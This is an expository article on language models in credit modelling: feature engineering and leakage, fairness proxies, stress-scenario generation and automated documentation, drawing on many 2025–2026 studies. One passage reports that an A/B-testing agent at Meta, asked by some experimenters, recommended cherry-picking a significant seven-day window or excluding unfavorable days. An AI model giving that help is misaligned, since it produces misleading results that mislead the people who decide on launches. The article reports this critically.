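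In a study with 31 machine-learning practitioners and students, people who worked this way got better results in less time and reported less mental effort than people who directed the language model themselves. But in the larger comparison on 13 classification datasets, GPT-4o took the place of the human expert. The researchers also describe only a training set and a validation set, with no separate test set, so their reported gains could shrink as LATTEArena's did. The people in the study judged which feature would predict better, not whether a lender ought to use it.

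*SymbolLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) finds candidate features with symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit the outcome. The program sorts the columns by how strongly they correlate with the outcome and runs the search only on groups of neighboring columns. The credit-g dataset has 20 columns, so the program searches 66 groups out of more than one million possible ones. A language model then turns the formulas into readable features and code, in two to five calls per dataset. The method uses the training data to find formulas, the validation data to refine them and the test data only for the final score.

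Under this stricter procedure, the gains were small. The method ranked first on five of six datasets, usually by a narrow margin, but on credit-g its accuracy was 77.00%, compared with 77.03% without added features. The seven other methods scored between 76.50% and 78.00%, and the dataset has so few rows that these differences may well be due to chance.

Language models have a clearer advantage where the data include text, which ordinary credit models can't use. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), Barlier and Skrlj of the advertising company Teads had GPT-5.4 define features with a short list of permitted values. One feature sorted Kickstarter projects by audience, such as families, artists or technology enthusiasts. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, then labeled every row. After each round, GPT-5.4 received pairs of cases that the predictive model had ranked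 in the wrong order and tried to define features that would separate them. Ten such features raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.764 for predicting whether a Kickstarter project would reach its goal, and from 0.761 to 0.837 for predicting whether readers would find a book review helpful.

Engineers can write a ratio of debt to income as a fixed line of code, but a text feature needs a model to label each new text, even after its definition is fixed. Teads can label an ad's text before the ad goes live, so the system that selects ads never waits for a language model. The extra features still slowed its predictions by 30–50%, while revenue in one live test rose by 6.6%. A lender that wants to classify how applicants describe their jobs gets the text only when they apply, so its feature puts a language model into every live decision, even though the model's answer looks like any other column in the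 data. The lender could avoid this by having the model write a fixed list of job categories and keywords at design time, but the list would miss unusual descriptions.

### Three proposals for the loan model

Suppose the lender from the earlier example asks a language model for new features, and all three of the following lower the validation loss. (The figures are again invented.)

**Debt to income including the new loan.** The existing ratio of 30% leaves out the loan the applicant is asking for. A $10,000 loan over three years at 12% interest costs $332 a month, which raises the ratio to 37%. The proposal is sound because it uses only the application and the bureau report, and a reviewer can see why it should predict repayment. But the code could mistakenly use the interest rate each past borrower received, which the lender set after judging that borrower's risk. The script should apply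 one reference rate to everybody, and engineers should test what it does when income is zero.

**Number of contacts with the lender's staff.** In the lender's records, 90% of the customers who defaulted had three or more contacts with staff, compared with 5% of those who repaid. In a sample with equal numbers of both, a rule that predicts default for anyone with three or more contacts would be right 92.5% of the time. But most of those contacts were calls from the collections department after a missed payment. New applicants have had none, so the rule would predict that all of them will repay.

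This is leakage, meaning that the data contain information about the outcome that the lender would not have when making a real decision. Testing on an untouched test set won't reveal it here, because the test rows come from the same records and contain the same calls. The lender can find it by checking when each input's value became known, and can enforce this check by giving the script a snapshot of each past account as it stood on the day of the application. New customers would then have zero contacts in the training data too, and the feature would stop helping. A sudden large improvement from one feature is also a reason to look for leakage.

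Leakage can be hard to see. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), an AI agent wrote database queries for features meant to summarize outcomes from the past week. For predictions dated midweek, two of these features could include outcomes from later in the same week. The researchers found the problem by reading the agent's log and asking it to check its work, and they excluded both features.

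Data preparation can also cause leakage. Suppose the language model proposes replacing each employer's name with the default rate among its employees. If only two past applicants worked there, half of that number is the applicant's own outcome. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect using random categories unrelated to the outcome. Computing the averages before separating the test data raised the AUC by 5.87 points with about two rows per category, and by 0.61 points with fifty. With about five rows per category, the average increase across all eight datasets and three types of predictive model was 2.42 points. Selecting features before the split added 1.93 points and letting copies of test rows into the training data added 1.52, while scaling numbers or filling gaps before the split made almost no difference. Sharma's rule is to split first and then learn everything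 from the training part alone. The benchmark leaves out fields recorded after the outcome, such as the collections calls, and Sharma notes that leakage in real systems can have far larger effects.

The repayment rate in an applicant's ZIP code may predict repayment on new cases, and the lender knows the ZIP code when it decides. But where neighborhoods are segregated, this rate can be a proxy for race, a protected characteristic on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate.

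To test for this, the lender can train the credit model with and without the feature, set both versions to approve 60% of applicants, and compare approval rates between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 63% and 57% without the feature, and 66% and 54% with it. The gap has doubled to 12 points. If the AUC has risen only from 0.780 to 0.783, the lender would need a very good reason to keep the feature. It should also look for a less harmful one that predicts about as well. US lenders generally may not ask personal loan applicants about their race, so they often have to estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses, which makes the test result less certain.

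Hollmann and colleagues showed how readily a language model proposes a proxy for gender, using an artificial dataset for predicting from first names whether someone was a doctor or a nurse. The few rows in the prompt linked men's names to doctors. GPT-4 proposed a feature for whether the name ended in "a" and commented that such names are more common among women. A reviewer who read that comment would have noticed the problem. Keeping only features that improve the validation score offers little protection, because a proxy improves the score if the past data contain the same bias. Hollmann and colleagues advise users not to apply CAAFE, their feature engineering method, to data with demographic information, or at least to check every feature with great care.

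Text features can be proxies too. Barlier and Skrlj's most influential feature for questions from the programming site Stack Overflow was a rating of the title's spelling and capitalization. Such a rating may be reasonable for judging a question's quality, but in a loan application it could penalize people who learned English late.

The table adds a useless feature that got through the validation step by luck, and gives the results one would expect:

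| Proposed feature | Untouched test set | Known at decision time? | Fairness test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt to income including the new loan | Gain holds up | Yes | Gap barely changes | Accept |
| Debt divided by the square of account age | Gain disappears | Yes | Gap barely changes | Reject |
| Number of contacts with staff | Large gain | No | Not needed | Reject |
| Repayment rate in the ZIP code | Gain holds up | Yes | Gap widens | Reject unless there is a strong justification |

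No single check catches all three bad features. The lender should check availability first, because this needs no training run and can remove whole columns before the language model sees them. The lender should use the test set last, and only once. If the team looks at the test result, changes the features and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set. Loans from a later period make an especially good test set, since the model will have to score future applicants.

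A named person makes the decision in the last column and can refuse a feature even if it improves every score. That person should read the code as well as the language model's comment, since Hollmann and colleagues warn that an explanation can sound logical without being true. Recomputing a few cases by hand will show whether the code matches the comment. Asking whether the lender could give the feature as a reason in a refusal notice also helps. An applicant can understand "Your debts would be too high with this loan" but not "debt divided by the square of account age".

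### Public data that the model may have memorized

Most of these studies use public datasets. A language model may have been trained on those datasets and on online tutorials that explain which features work. Holding back test rows does not solve this, because the model may have been trained on those rows as well.

Küken and colleagues tested whether language models had memorized 35 public datasets by asking them to complete rows and values. They excluded eight datasets that failed the test with at least one of the four models. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case among models that make predictions directly from tables. All 753 evaluation rows of a dataset on women's employment, including the answers, were in the training data.

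To address memorization, Hollmann and colleagues added four datasets that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. Their method, CAAFE, improved the AUC on all four, but by at most 0.010. Li and colleagues added a company's private dataset for predicting which users would make a purchase. Their method beat the best earlier method on it by more than a point of AUC. Memorization can't explain that gain, but without a test set, overfitting still could.

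A lender can run a better test than any of these on its own loan records, which are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. It can hold back the most recent loans whose outcomes it knows, let the language model propose features from the older ones, and compare the result with its existing scorecard on the held-back loans. This takes little computing time, since Hao and colleagues found that simple prompting runs in about a tenth of the time that the older automatic tools need.

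## Scenario design

Testing a credit model on held-back loans shows how it performs in the economy of the past few years. To estimate its losses in a severe recession, a lender has to describe that recession in a stress scenario. The scenario usually consists of paths for variables such as unemployment and house prices, with a story that explains them. A language model can write stress scenarios, but their events have not happened, so nobody can score them against past outcomes the way one scores a feature.

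### What a scenario has to be

The US Federal Reserve writes a scenario every year to test large banks, 32 of them in 2026. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027, share prices fall by about 58% within three quarters, and house prices fall by 30%. The scenario sets 28 variables for each of 13 quarters.

A useful scenario is severe enough to strain the bank, yet plausible enough that managers would act on the result. These aims conflict, since the worst imaginable combination of shocks is also one of the least likely. The variables must also be consistent. Unemployment of 10% doesn't fit with booming output unless the scenario includes a reason for both. The scenario must also be relevant to what the bank owns. A lender that makes only personal loans would learn very little from testing a collapse in office prices.

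The Federal Reserve handles these requirements separately. People choose the severity within published ranges, and for 2026 they mostly chose values in or near the most severe third. A small economic model then computes output, income and inflation consistent with the chosen unemployment path. Banks with large trading operations face an additional market shock. Severity remains a judgment that others can dispute. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year.

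A loss model estimates how much money a lender would lose under the scenario. In the simplest version, the expected loss on a set of loans is the amount lent, times the share of loans that default, times the share of each defaulted loan that the lender never recovers. Suppose a lender has $200 million in personal loans, 4% of them default in a normal year, and it loses 60% of each defaulted loan. The expected loss is $4.8 million. If a model fitted to past recessions predicts that defaults would rise to 9% under the scenario, the expected loss rises to $10.8 million, but that estimate will be wrong if the 9% is wrong, even if the scenario is good.

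### A pipeline for recession scenarios

Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, a study revised in 2026, had language models write recessions for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The pipeline has five steps:

1. **Inputs.** The program collects the International Monetary Fund's growth and inflation projections for 2027 and the central bank's current policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets. It may add profiles of similar countries, recent headlines or both. One of 30 handwritten templates supplies the kind of crisis, such as one that spreads from emerging markets, and a range for how far growth should fall below the projection.
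2. **Structured output.** The model returns growth, inflation and the policy rate for the end of 2027, the change in each from the baseline, an explanation, a severity label and a list of vulnerable sectors.
3. **Plausibility gates.** Fixed rules reject extreme values, such as inflation above 20% or a policy rate above 15%, and some contradictory combinations. Growth must be at least half a percentage point below the projection. A score from 0 to 5 then rates the explanation and its fit with the numbers, and scenarios below 2.5 fail.
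4. **Conversion to deviations.** The program subtracts the baseline from each level. If the projection is 2% growth and the scenario has −2%, the deviation is −4 points.
5. **Loss model.** A statistical model translates the three deviations into returns on two investment portfolios. It simulates 20,000 possible paths over 63 trading days and records the loss that only the worst 5% of paths exceed, known as value at risk.

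The link between the economy and the portfolios in the last step is an assumption. Soleimani set it so that each point of missing growth lowers US share prices by 3.5% over the quarter, and also tried 2% and 5%. An estimate of the link from 43 quarters of US data had the wrong sign, and its 95% confidence interval contained none of the three values.

The resulting losses therefore depend on that choice. For a portfolio of 60% US shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold, value at risk averaged 3.94 times its historical level, or a loss of about 19% instead of 4.9%. The same losses are only 2.43 times as large as a different standard baseline. Both portfolios also consist mainly of US shares whichever country is in recession, so the study can't show whether a scenario for Italy would be relevant to an Italian bank. The comparisons between scenarios are more informative than the size of the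 losses.

### Where the severity came from

Soleimani ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna twice with the same settings and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B once. Each run covered seven countries, 30 templates and four combinations of extra information, for 840 planned scenarios. The gates accepted 838 scenarios from each GPT-5.6-luna run and 744 from the Llama run, or 2,420 in all. Soleimani also ran GPT-5.6-luna once without the severity ranges in the templates. Eight ablations, which each change one part of a system to see its effect, varied the loss calculation.

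The table shows how far growth fell below the projection, in percentage points, grouped by the label the model gave its own scenario. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Label | GPT-5.6-luna | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 1.98 (0.25) | 2.84 (1.76) |
| Severe | 3.99 (0.49) | 3.96 (1.99) |
| Systemic | 6.32 (0.58) | 5.43 (2.91) |

Both models ordered the three levels correctly, but GPT-5.6-luna largely returned the numbers it had received. Its averages lie within 0.2 points of the middle of each range, although the prompt told it not to default to the middle. The choice of template explained 87% of the variation in its losses left after accounting for the other factors. The ten most severe scenarios all came from the emerging-markets template, so leaving it out would have removed the entire extreme end.

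Without the ranges, GPT-5.6-luna produced milder recessions, with the average shortfall shrinking from 3.85 to 2.20 points and value at risk falling by 17%. The model still labeled 95% of these scenarios severe. A bank that asked for "a severe recession" and trusted the label could hold too little capital. But the milder recessions may be more realistic. Soleimani did not compare either set of scenarios with expert judgments or later events, so the experiment shows only that the ranges accounted for much of the severity.

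Some differences between countries reflected the projections they were measured against rather than insight into their economies. The average shortfall was larger for the United States (4.10 points) than for Italy (3.51) because the US projection was higher to begin with. Output itself shrank less in the United States (2.0%) than in Italy (3.0%), so the larger shortfall shouldn't be read as a judgment that the US economy is more fragile.

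Llama-3.1-8B varied its numbers more, but they were often inconsistent. In 90% of its scenarios that passed the gates, at least one stated change differed by more than half a point from the difference between the stated level and the baseline. For example, a model might give growth of −1%, against a baseline of 1%, and call it a shortfall of four points instead of two. GPT-5.6-luna's arithmetic was right every time. A simple subtraction found the errors, and this check would be worth keeping even with a model that passes it.

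Reading a scenario's explanation is a poor substitute for checking its numbers. Soleimani used a separate language classifier to score how severe each explanation sounded, and the scores were only weakly related to the growth figures (a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-5.6-luna's first run). The true relationship may be stronger, because the classifier had never been compared with experts' ratings and the correlation was stronger among the contained scenarios. A risk committee usually discusses the explanation, while the capital calculation uses the numbers, so the committee's approval of the explanation does not guarantee that the numbers are sound.

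When Soleimani repeated the GPT-5.6-luna run, only 54% of the growth figures and 57% of the titles were identical. One policy rate differed by 3.8 points, but the average loss multiples agreed to within 0.007. A bank can therefore generate the scenarios again if it wants the distribution of losses, but it needs the stored file if it has built its plans around a particular scenario.

### Reading a level as a change

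The conversion step prevents an error that is easy to make and hard to see. Suppose a scenario has four central banks each cutting their policy rate by half a point, from the rates in force in August 2026. The model reports the new levels, and a program mistakes them for changes. Suppose also that a bond fund loses about 7% of its value for each point by which rates rise, and gains as much when they fall. (The cut and the bond fund are invented.)

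| Country | Current rate | Rate in scenario | True change | Misread change | True effect on bonds | Effect after misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.625% | 3.125% | −0.5 | +3.125 | +3.5% | −21.9% |
| United Kingdom | 3.75% | 3.25% | −0.5 | +3.25 | +3.5% | −22.8% |
| Germany | 2.25% | 1.75% | −0.5 | +1.75 | +3.5% | −12.3% |
| Japan | 1.00% | 0.50% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.5% | −3.5% |

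The misreading turns a gain into a loss. It also creates differences between countries that are not in the scenario, because the error equals each country's current rate. On $100 million of bonds, the US result is wrong by about $25 million. A range check would not help, since Soleimani's gate allows changes of up to 15 points. Asking the model for both the level and the change helps, because a program can subtract the baseline from the level and check whether the result matches the change.

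Subtraction works only if the baseline is sound. Soleimani compares a policy rate at the end of 2027 with the rate in August 2026, which assumes that central banks would otherwise have left rates unchanged for five quarters. If markets already expect a cut of one point, a scenario with that same cut looks like a shock. Moving the baseline by one point in either direction changed the average value at risk by about 6%.

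### Defining plausibility mathematically

Soleimani's gates can reject absurd numbers, but they don't estimate how likely a scenario is. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) starts from probability instead. Large-deviations theory describes how quickly the probability of rare events shrinks as they become more extreme. It shows that when a very unlikely event happens, it almost always happens in close to the most likely way it could.

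Deo applies this to losses. Let *L* be the loss caused by a set of shocks and *u* a high threshold. Under the method's assumptions,

P(*L* > *u*) ≈ e^(−*t*(*u*)·*m*), where *m* = min *I*(*z*) over all *z* that cause such a loss

Here *z* is a combination of shocks, rescaled so that rare values of different shocks are comparable. *I*(*z*) measures how unlikely the combination is, and *t*(*u*) grows with the threshold. A scenario is plausible if, after rescaling, it lies close to a combination that reaches the minimum *m*. Deo proves that, given a large enough loss, the probability that a scenario lies more than a fixed distance from those combinations becomes exponentially small.

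Suppose a lender wants scenarios with a loss of at least 6, where the loss is the sum of two independent shocks. Each shock exceeds *a* with probability e^(−*a*^1.5). Both shocks then exceed 3 about once in 33,000 cases, while the first alone exceeds 6 only once in 2.4 million, so two moderate shocks are the likelier cause. If extreme values are more common and the exponent is 0.9, both shocks exceed 3 once in 216 cases and the first alone exceeds 6 once in 151, which makes one big shock the likelier cause. Few people would guess this difference from looking at a list of scenarios.

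To generate scenarios, Deo's program takes past observations and stretches them. It multiplies the largest shock in each observation by a factor *s* and the others by less, according to the formula

new *z*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ · *s*^*k*ⱼ, where *k*ⱼ = log(1 + *z*ⱼ) / log(1 + largest *z*)

With *s* = 2, an observation's shocks of 3 and 1 become 6 and 1.41. The program computes the loss for every stretched observation and keeps those whose loss exceeds the threshold. Deo suggests the smallest *s* that leaves about 50 scenarios.

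Deo tested the method on simulated networks of insurers and banks, giving it between 250 and 1,000 observations and comparing its scenarios with a reference drawn from a million. For the insurers, one threshold was a loss so large that it occurs once in a thousand cases. At that threshold, the method's scenarios came close to the reference, including in how many institutions were in distress and how concentrated the losses were. A Gaussian copula, a common statistical model for combining risks, produced no scenario above the threshold in 100,000 draws.

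Deo generated the test data from a known model that satisfies the theory's assumptions, which real markets may not satisfy. The assumptions rule out shocks whose extremes follow a power law, although models of financial losses often include such shocks. The user must also supply the loss function, so a bank with an unreliable model of how the economy affects its losses would get a precise but misleading result.

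Soleimani's method and Deo's could complement each other. Deo's defines plausibility and finds which combinations of shocks cause large losses, but it outputs a list of numbers with no story, and it can't include a kind of event that has no variable in the data. A language model can describe how the effects of a new trade embargo might spread from ports to car factories to their employees' loans, but it doesn't give a reliable probability for that chain of events. A bank could have a language model suggest risks worth adding as variables and then, once it has data on them, use Deo's method to find dangerous combinations. No one seems to have tested the two methods together.

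### Driving tests

When testing self-driving software, engineers can use a simulator to find out within seconds whether a scenario causes a failure. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used this to let language models search for collisions. The car under test drives on a simulated highway with two other cars. For each of the other cars, a scenario lists six speeds and six positions, one of each for every ten seconds. Positions are relative to the tested car, such as "front left".

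A small model, gpt-5-nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. A fixed program discards malformed ones and limits speeds to 0–60 mph, and the simulator runs the rest. The next prompt includes the collisions and near misses. If the last ten scenarios show no progress toward more or earlier collisions, a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, suggests a new strategy.

Ghazal and colleagues ran about 9,000 scenarios, half with the tested car aiming for 60 mph and half for about 48 mph. They compared the results with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best scenarios so far, and with ChatScene, a language-model method that gets no feedback from the simulator:

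| Method | Scenarios ending in a collision | Collisions per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with feedback | 90.8% | 136 |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.1% | 179 |
| ChatScene, no feedback | 64.0% | Less than a third of the first method's |

The genetic algorithm found more collisions per hour, but its results varied much more between runs. Ghazal and colleagues suspect that it sometimes placed a car right beside the tested one, causing a burst of immediate crashes.

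A crash that no driver could have prevented reveals little about the software. Ghazal and colleagues therefore counted a collision as avoidable if, in the last two seconds before impact, the tested car had at least five meters of free space to the side or enough room to brake. By this rough measure, which uses thresholds the researchers chose themselves, 60% of the language models' collisions were avoidable on average, but only 40% at the higher speed.

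The experiment gives little evidence that the stronger model's advice helped. In the faster setup, scenarios written after it had intervened made up 78% of all scenarios and produced 77% of the collisions. The collision rate was 90.8% with its advice and 92.6% without. This comparison is somewhat biased against the advice, because the stronger model intervened only when the search was stuck.

*TrafficAlign* (2026) tested whether such scenarios can improve driving software. Its language-model scenarios caused collisions at a rate up to 10.8% higher than ChatScene's. Fine-tuning three driving models on them reduced the average collision rate on separate test scenarios by up to 36.1%. Both projects restrict the model to a formal scenario format. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) explains that models that write driving scenarios directly tend to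 produce syntax errors, contradictions and invented details.

### Who should do which part

The driving results support letting a language model control the search for severe cases when a simulator can measure each result and mistakes waste only computing time. Lenders have no such simulator for recessions. Their loss models are estimates, so a program that searched for the largest loss would choose scenarios partly because of errors in those models.

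At a lender, people should therefore set the severity of the scenario. A risk committee might decide that regional unemployment doubles from 4.5% to 9%, using past recessions and, where it has enough data, a statistical method such as Deo's. The language model can then propose several ways this could happen, such as the closure of a large employer or a fall in farm prices, and list the borrowers each would hit. In Soleimani's two GPT-5.6-luna runs, the ten most frequently named vulnerable sectors were the same. Repeatable lists can still be wrong, so someone who knows the borrowers has to review them.

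It is less clear whether a language model or an economic model should fill in inflation and interest rates. Soleimani counts their response to the recession among the language model's useful contributions, and GPT-5.6-luna produced both rises and falls to suit different stories. But nobody has tested whether the combinations are realistic. An economic model like the Federal Reserve's is the safer choice because people can inspect its equations, and they give the same answer each time.

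Ordinary code should do the subtraction, the consistency checks and the loss calculation. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the same way for what-if questions about legal and medical cases. The language model only translates a user's change into a formal statement, which the user must confirm. The paper describes the tool but does not measure whether people reach better conclusions with it.

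A bank can do all of this well and still prepare for the same few crises as its competitors and overlook the same others. Soleimani warns that if many institutions give similar prompts to similar models, their scenarios may be much more alike than the varied stories make them seem. Using different models and templates would help, as would having staff write some scenarios before they see the model's.

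## Documentation

Every feature, rule and scenario a lender uses needs a written account of what it does, how well it works and why someone accepted it. The people who built the system may have left by the time it goes wrong, and validators and auditors never saw them build it. A language model can draft this account at design time, and people can then check and freeze it. An error can still spread, because many readers will rely on the document instead of the code. For example, if the account of the loan model doesn't mention that a substitute value is used when a credit limit is missing, an underwriter has no reason to doubt a utilization of 70% calculated from that value.

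The documentation of a decision system, parts of which the law may require, has to cover at least the following (the figures are invented):

| Part | Example for the loan model | Who relies on it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for personal loans up to $25,000, not for mortgages | Teams that want to reuse the model | The decision of a named owner |
| Data | 38,000 loans made from 2019 to 2023 | Validators | The training record |
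| Assumptions | The highest past balance stands in for a missing credit limit | Underwriters, staff who write refusal notices | The feature script |
| Tests | AUC of 0.78 on 5,000 later loans | Managers who approve the model | The stored test result |
| Limits | Less reliable for people with under a year of credit history | Underwriters | Test results for that group |
| Changes | Version 7 adds the new loan's payment to the debt ratio | Engineers, auditors | A comparison of the two scripts |

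Some of these entries, such as the number of loans or the version of a script, are facts that a program can copy from a file. Having a language model retype them only adds a chance of error. The claim about short credit histories needs evidence, and a language model can write it just as fluently if nobody tested that group. A language model can set out the considerations for deciding whether a scorecard with an AUC of 0.78 is good enough to use, but a person has to make that judgment and take responsibility for it.

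### From source files to a signed document

A careful drafting process has five steps:

1. A program collects the sources, such as the training record, the feature script, the test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the model.
2. The language model fills in a template with fixed sections and writes "insufficient information" where the sources have no answer.
3. It adds to each claim a reference to the file and passage that support it.
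4. Software checks that no section is empty, that every reference leads to a real file and that the numbers match. A person compares the remaining claims with the sources.
5. The people responsible for the system write or confirm the judgments and sign.

Even finding the right passages is difficult. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automatic documentation, tested five models on matching passages to the sections of a standard document. The best model's top match was right 64% of the time. For two specialized search models, which sort passages by similarity of meaning, the figure was at most 14%.

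Suppose the language model drafts this sentence about the loan model: "Independent testing showed that the model is highly accurate, with correct predictions for 95.1% of applicants." The reference leads to a stored test result for version 7 of the scorecard. The test used 5,000 loans that the lender made in early 2024, under the previous scorecard, and then followed for 24 months. If a score below 160 counts as a prediction of default, version 7 was right about 4,660 of them. Four parts of the sentence need correcting:

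| Draft | What the stored result shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent testing" | The developers ran the test | Name the developers |
| "highly accurate" | 4,700 of the 5,000 borrowers repaid, so predicting that everyone repays is right 94.0% of the time | Remove the phrase and give this comparison |
| "95.1%" | This is the result on the validation data, which the team used to choose features | 93.2%, the result on the test data |
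| "applicants" | All 5,000 people had received a loan | "borrowers" |

The corrected text reads: "On 5,000 loans from early 2024 that the developers held back, version 7 correctly predicted whether the borrower would default within 24 months in 93.2% of cases. Predicting that no borrower would default would have been correct in 94.0%. The AUC was 0.78." The text includes the AUC because a scorecard can rank borrowers usefully even when its accuracy at one cutoff looks poor.

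A program that only checked whether the number 95.1 appeared in the cited file would have found it and accepted the sentence. Having the template take the figure directly from the test-data field is safer, because the language model then never types it. The other three corrections need a reader who knows what the test involved.

### Automatic model cards

Researchers have studied this kind of drafting mostly on model cards, standard documents that describe a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) began with the easier task of rearranging existing text. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to sort the content of 48 detailed cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, into a standard template without adding or dropping anything. To check for omissions, they split each original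 card into single pieces of information, with a median of 69 per card, and looked for each piece in the new version.

The median card kept 93.8% of its pieces and six cards kept them all, but the worst kept only 47.9%. The lost pieces were typically tips on using the model and explanations of the developers' choices. Of the 1,440 subsections, 28 contained misplaced text and 147 contained something invented or misread. Invented content was most common in sections that require interpretation, and the citation sections had none. Fifteen cards had invented content about the intended users, usually a longer list of user groups than in the original, and 15 had it in the ethics section, where the model often copied the template's instructions.

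Three runs produced very similar cards, with a median similarity of 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same content. This suggests that the output is stable but not that it is accurate, because the score does not drop when every run invents the same user group.

Toma and colleagues then removed the existing cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from each model's files and research paper, with a source for every claim. A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards entirely correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the others. About 60% of the errors were claims that did not match the source they cited, such as a wrong dataset size, and another 23% were guesses that no source supported. Someone therefore still has to check the claims, though the references show where to look.

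A card can also be accurate and mostly empty. For *MetaGAI*, Zhang and colleagues built reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets from their papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. One language model collected the evidence, three others wrote drafts, and larger models merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. The researchers then gave ten models only the papers. On model cards, GPT-5-Mini scored 4.32 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source, but it filled in only 22% of the fields that the reference cards had filled. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.50 and still left out 21%. (Its lead may be somewhat flattering, since the same model had collected the evidence for the reference cards.)

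Giving Qwen all three sources instead of just the paper barely changed the judges' scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was overlooking evidence it already had. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields on straightforward topics such as model details, but fewer than half of those on ethics and maintenance.

People don't write these sections well either. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *RiskRAG* that only 14% of 450,000 cards on Hugging Face mentioned risks, and 96% of those had the same text as a small set of earlier cards. A language model given such cards as examples will produce more boilerplate. The paper's tool retrieves risks from the cards with original text and from 649 reported incidents, and links each risk to a particular use. When 50 developers assessed a model for use in hiring, 74% preferred the tool's report to a standard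 card. For the loan model, a list of risks from such a tool could be a good draft of the limits section, as long as the person responsible checks it and removes what doesn't apply.

### Reasons vary more than facts

Documentation has to explain choices as well as record them. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, tested both on an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simulated individuals follow rules. (These "agents" are unrelated to language-model agents.) The simulation concerned staff and customers in a shop. Siebers and Frantz gave four language models the published paper about it and 44 questions on how its creators had used data, and they ran one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, eight times. They then compared the answers with each other and with a report that a person had completed earlier:

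| Type of question | Number | Similarity across eight DeepSeek runs | Similarity between the four models | Similarity between models and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as the publication's details | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Descriptive: what data, which sources | 23 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Explanatory: why | 13 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Evaluative: how good is the reporting | 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | No human answers |

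When asked how the data had shaped the simulation and why, three of the models pointed to the small samples, while Gemini described a rule that lets staff swap roles. The other two questions were yes-or-no questions.

The scores measure whether two answers cover the same topics, so a low score does not mean the model is wrong. For example, the human report gave the simulation's purpose as prediction, while DeepSeek gave it as explanation and description. Siebers, who co-wrote the original paper, and Frantz judged DeepSeek right.

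One paper is limited evidence for such figures, but the pattern suggests that a lender can easily check each explanation by having the model draft it several times and comparing the reasons. If they differ, the sources may not contain a clear reason, and the reviewer should ask the people who made the choice. Siebers and Frantz also recommend that the finished document state which language model and prompt version produced it, how many runs there were and what kind of human review followed.

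### Reports with a fixed structure at Meta

Some documentation has to be produced daily, such as reports on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to randomly chosen users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that retrieves, checks and reports test results, while people decide whether to launch the new version. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and fixed code computes every number. At first the model wrote Python for most requests, but this was slow, and mistakes appeared only when the code ran. It now mainly uses tools that accept a fixed set of inputs and reject an invalid request before running it.

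The agent has 97 "skills", which are written instructions for combining tools to reach a goal. Only 12 of them concern retrieving and analyzing results, although such requests make up 45% of its use. Another 52 concern whether a result is trustworthy, covering statistical validity (17), the causes of anomalies (14), how users are assigned to versions (9), whether the data is ready (6) and technical incidents (6). A number is easy to retrieve but useless if something went wrong earlier. In one case, the agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counting events twice on days when the experiment changed versions.

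When the model wrote reports freely, their structure changed from run to run and their tables didn't always match the evidence. Meta now uses a template tool that releases a report only if every section has content and every table and figure links to a result from the fixed code. This lets readers compare one day's report with the next. On the three most common kinds of report, matching sections became more alike across repeated runs, but Daley and colleagues don't say by how much or show that the reports became more accurate.

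They see stronger evidence in the answers the agent drafted for a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill in and no results to cite. A language-model judge rated these answers correct clearly less often. The comparison is suggestive, but forum questions may also be harder. Another change, limiting the agent's reference library to material that experts had vetted, improved its answers because the company's older documents contradicted each other.

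The gate does not prevent a misleading selection of true numbers. Some experimenters asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a reason to exclude an unfavorable day, and in some sessions the agent recommended such tricks. If a change has no effect and a team checks 20 unrelated metrics at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. Meta now audits sessions for such searches. A lender can reduce the same risk by deciding, before anyone sees the test results, which ones the documentation must include.

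### Well-written drafts of the wrong thing

Design papers and meeting notes describe the system people intended to build, and a language model may rely on them more than on the code. One card in Toma and colleagues' study stated that the speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 splits sound into 80 frequency channels. The card correctly cited the paper, but Whisper large-v3's configuration file has 128. Removing the papers changed the generated cards more than removing the configuration files did, so the model that wrote the cards seems to have relied mainly on prose. The template should therefore accept only the code, its configuration or a test record as a source for anything that code determines.

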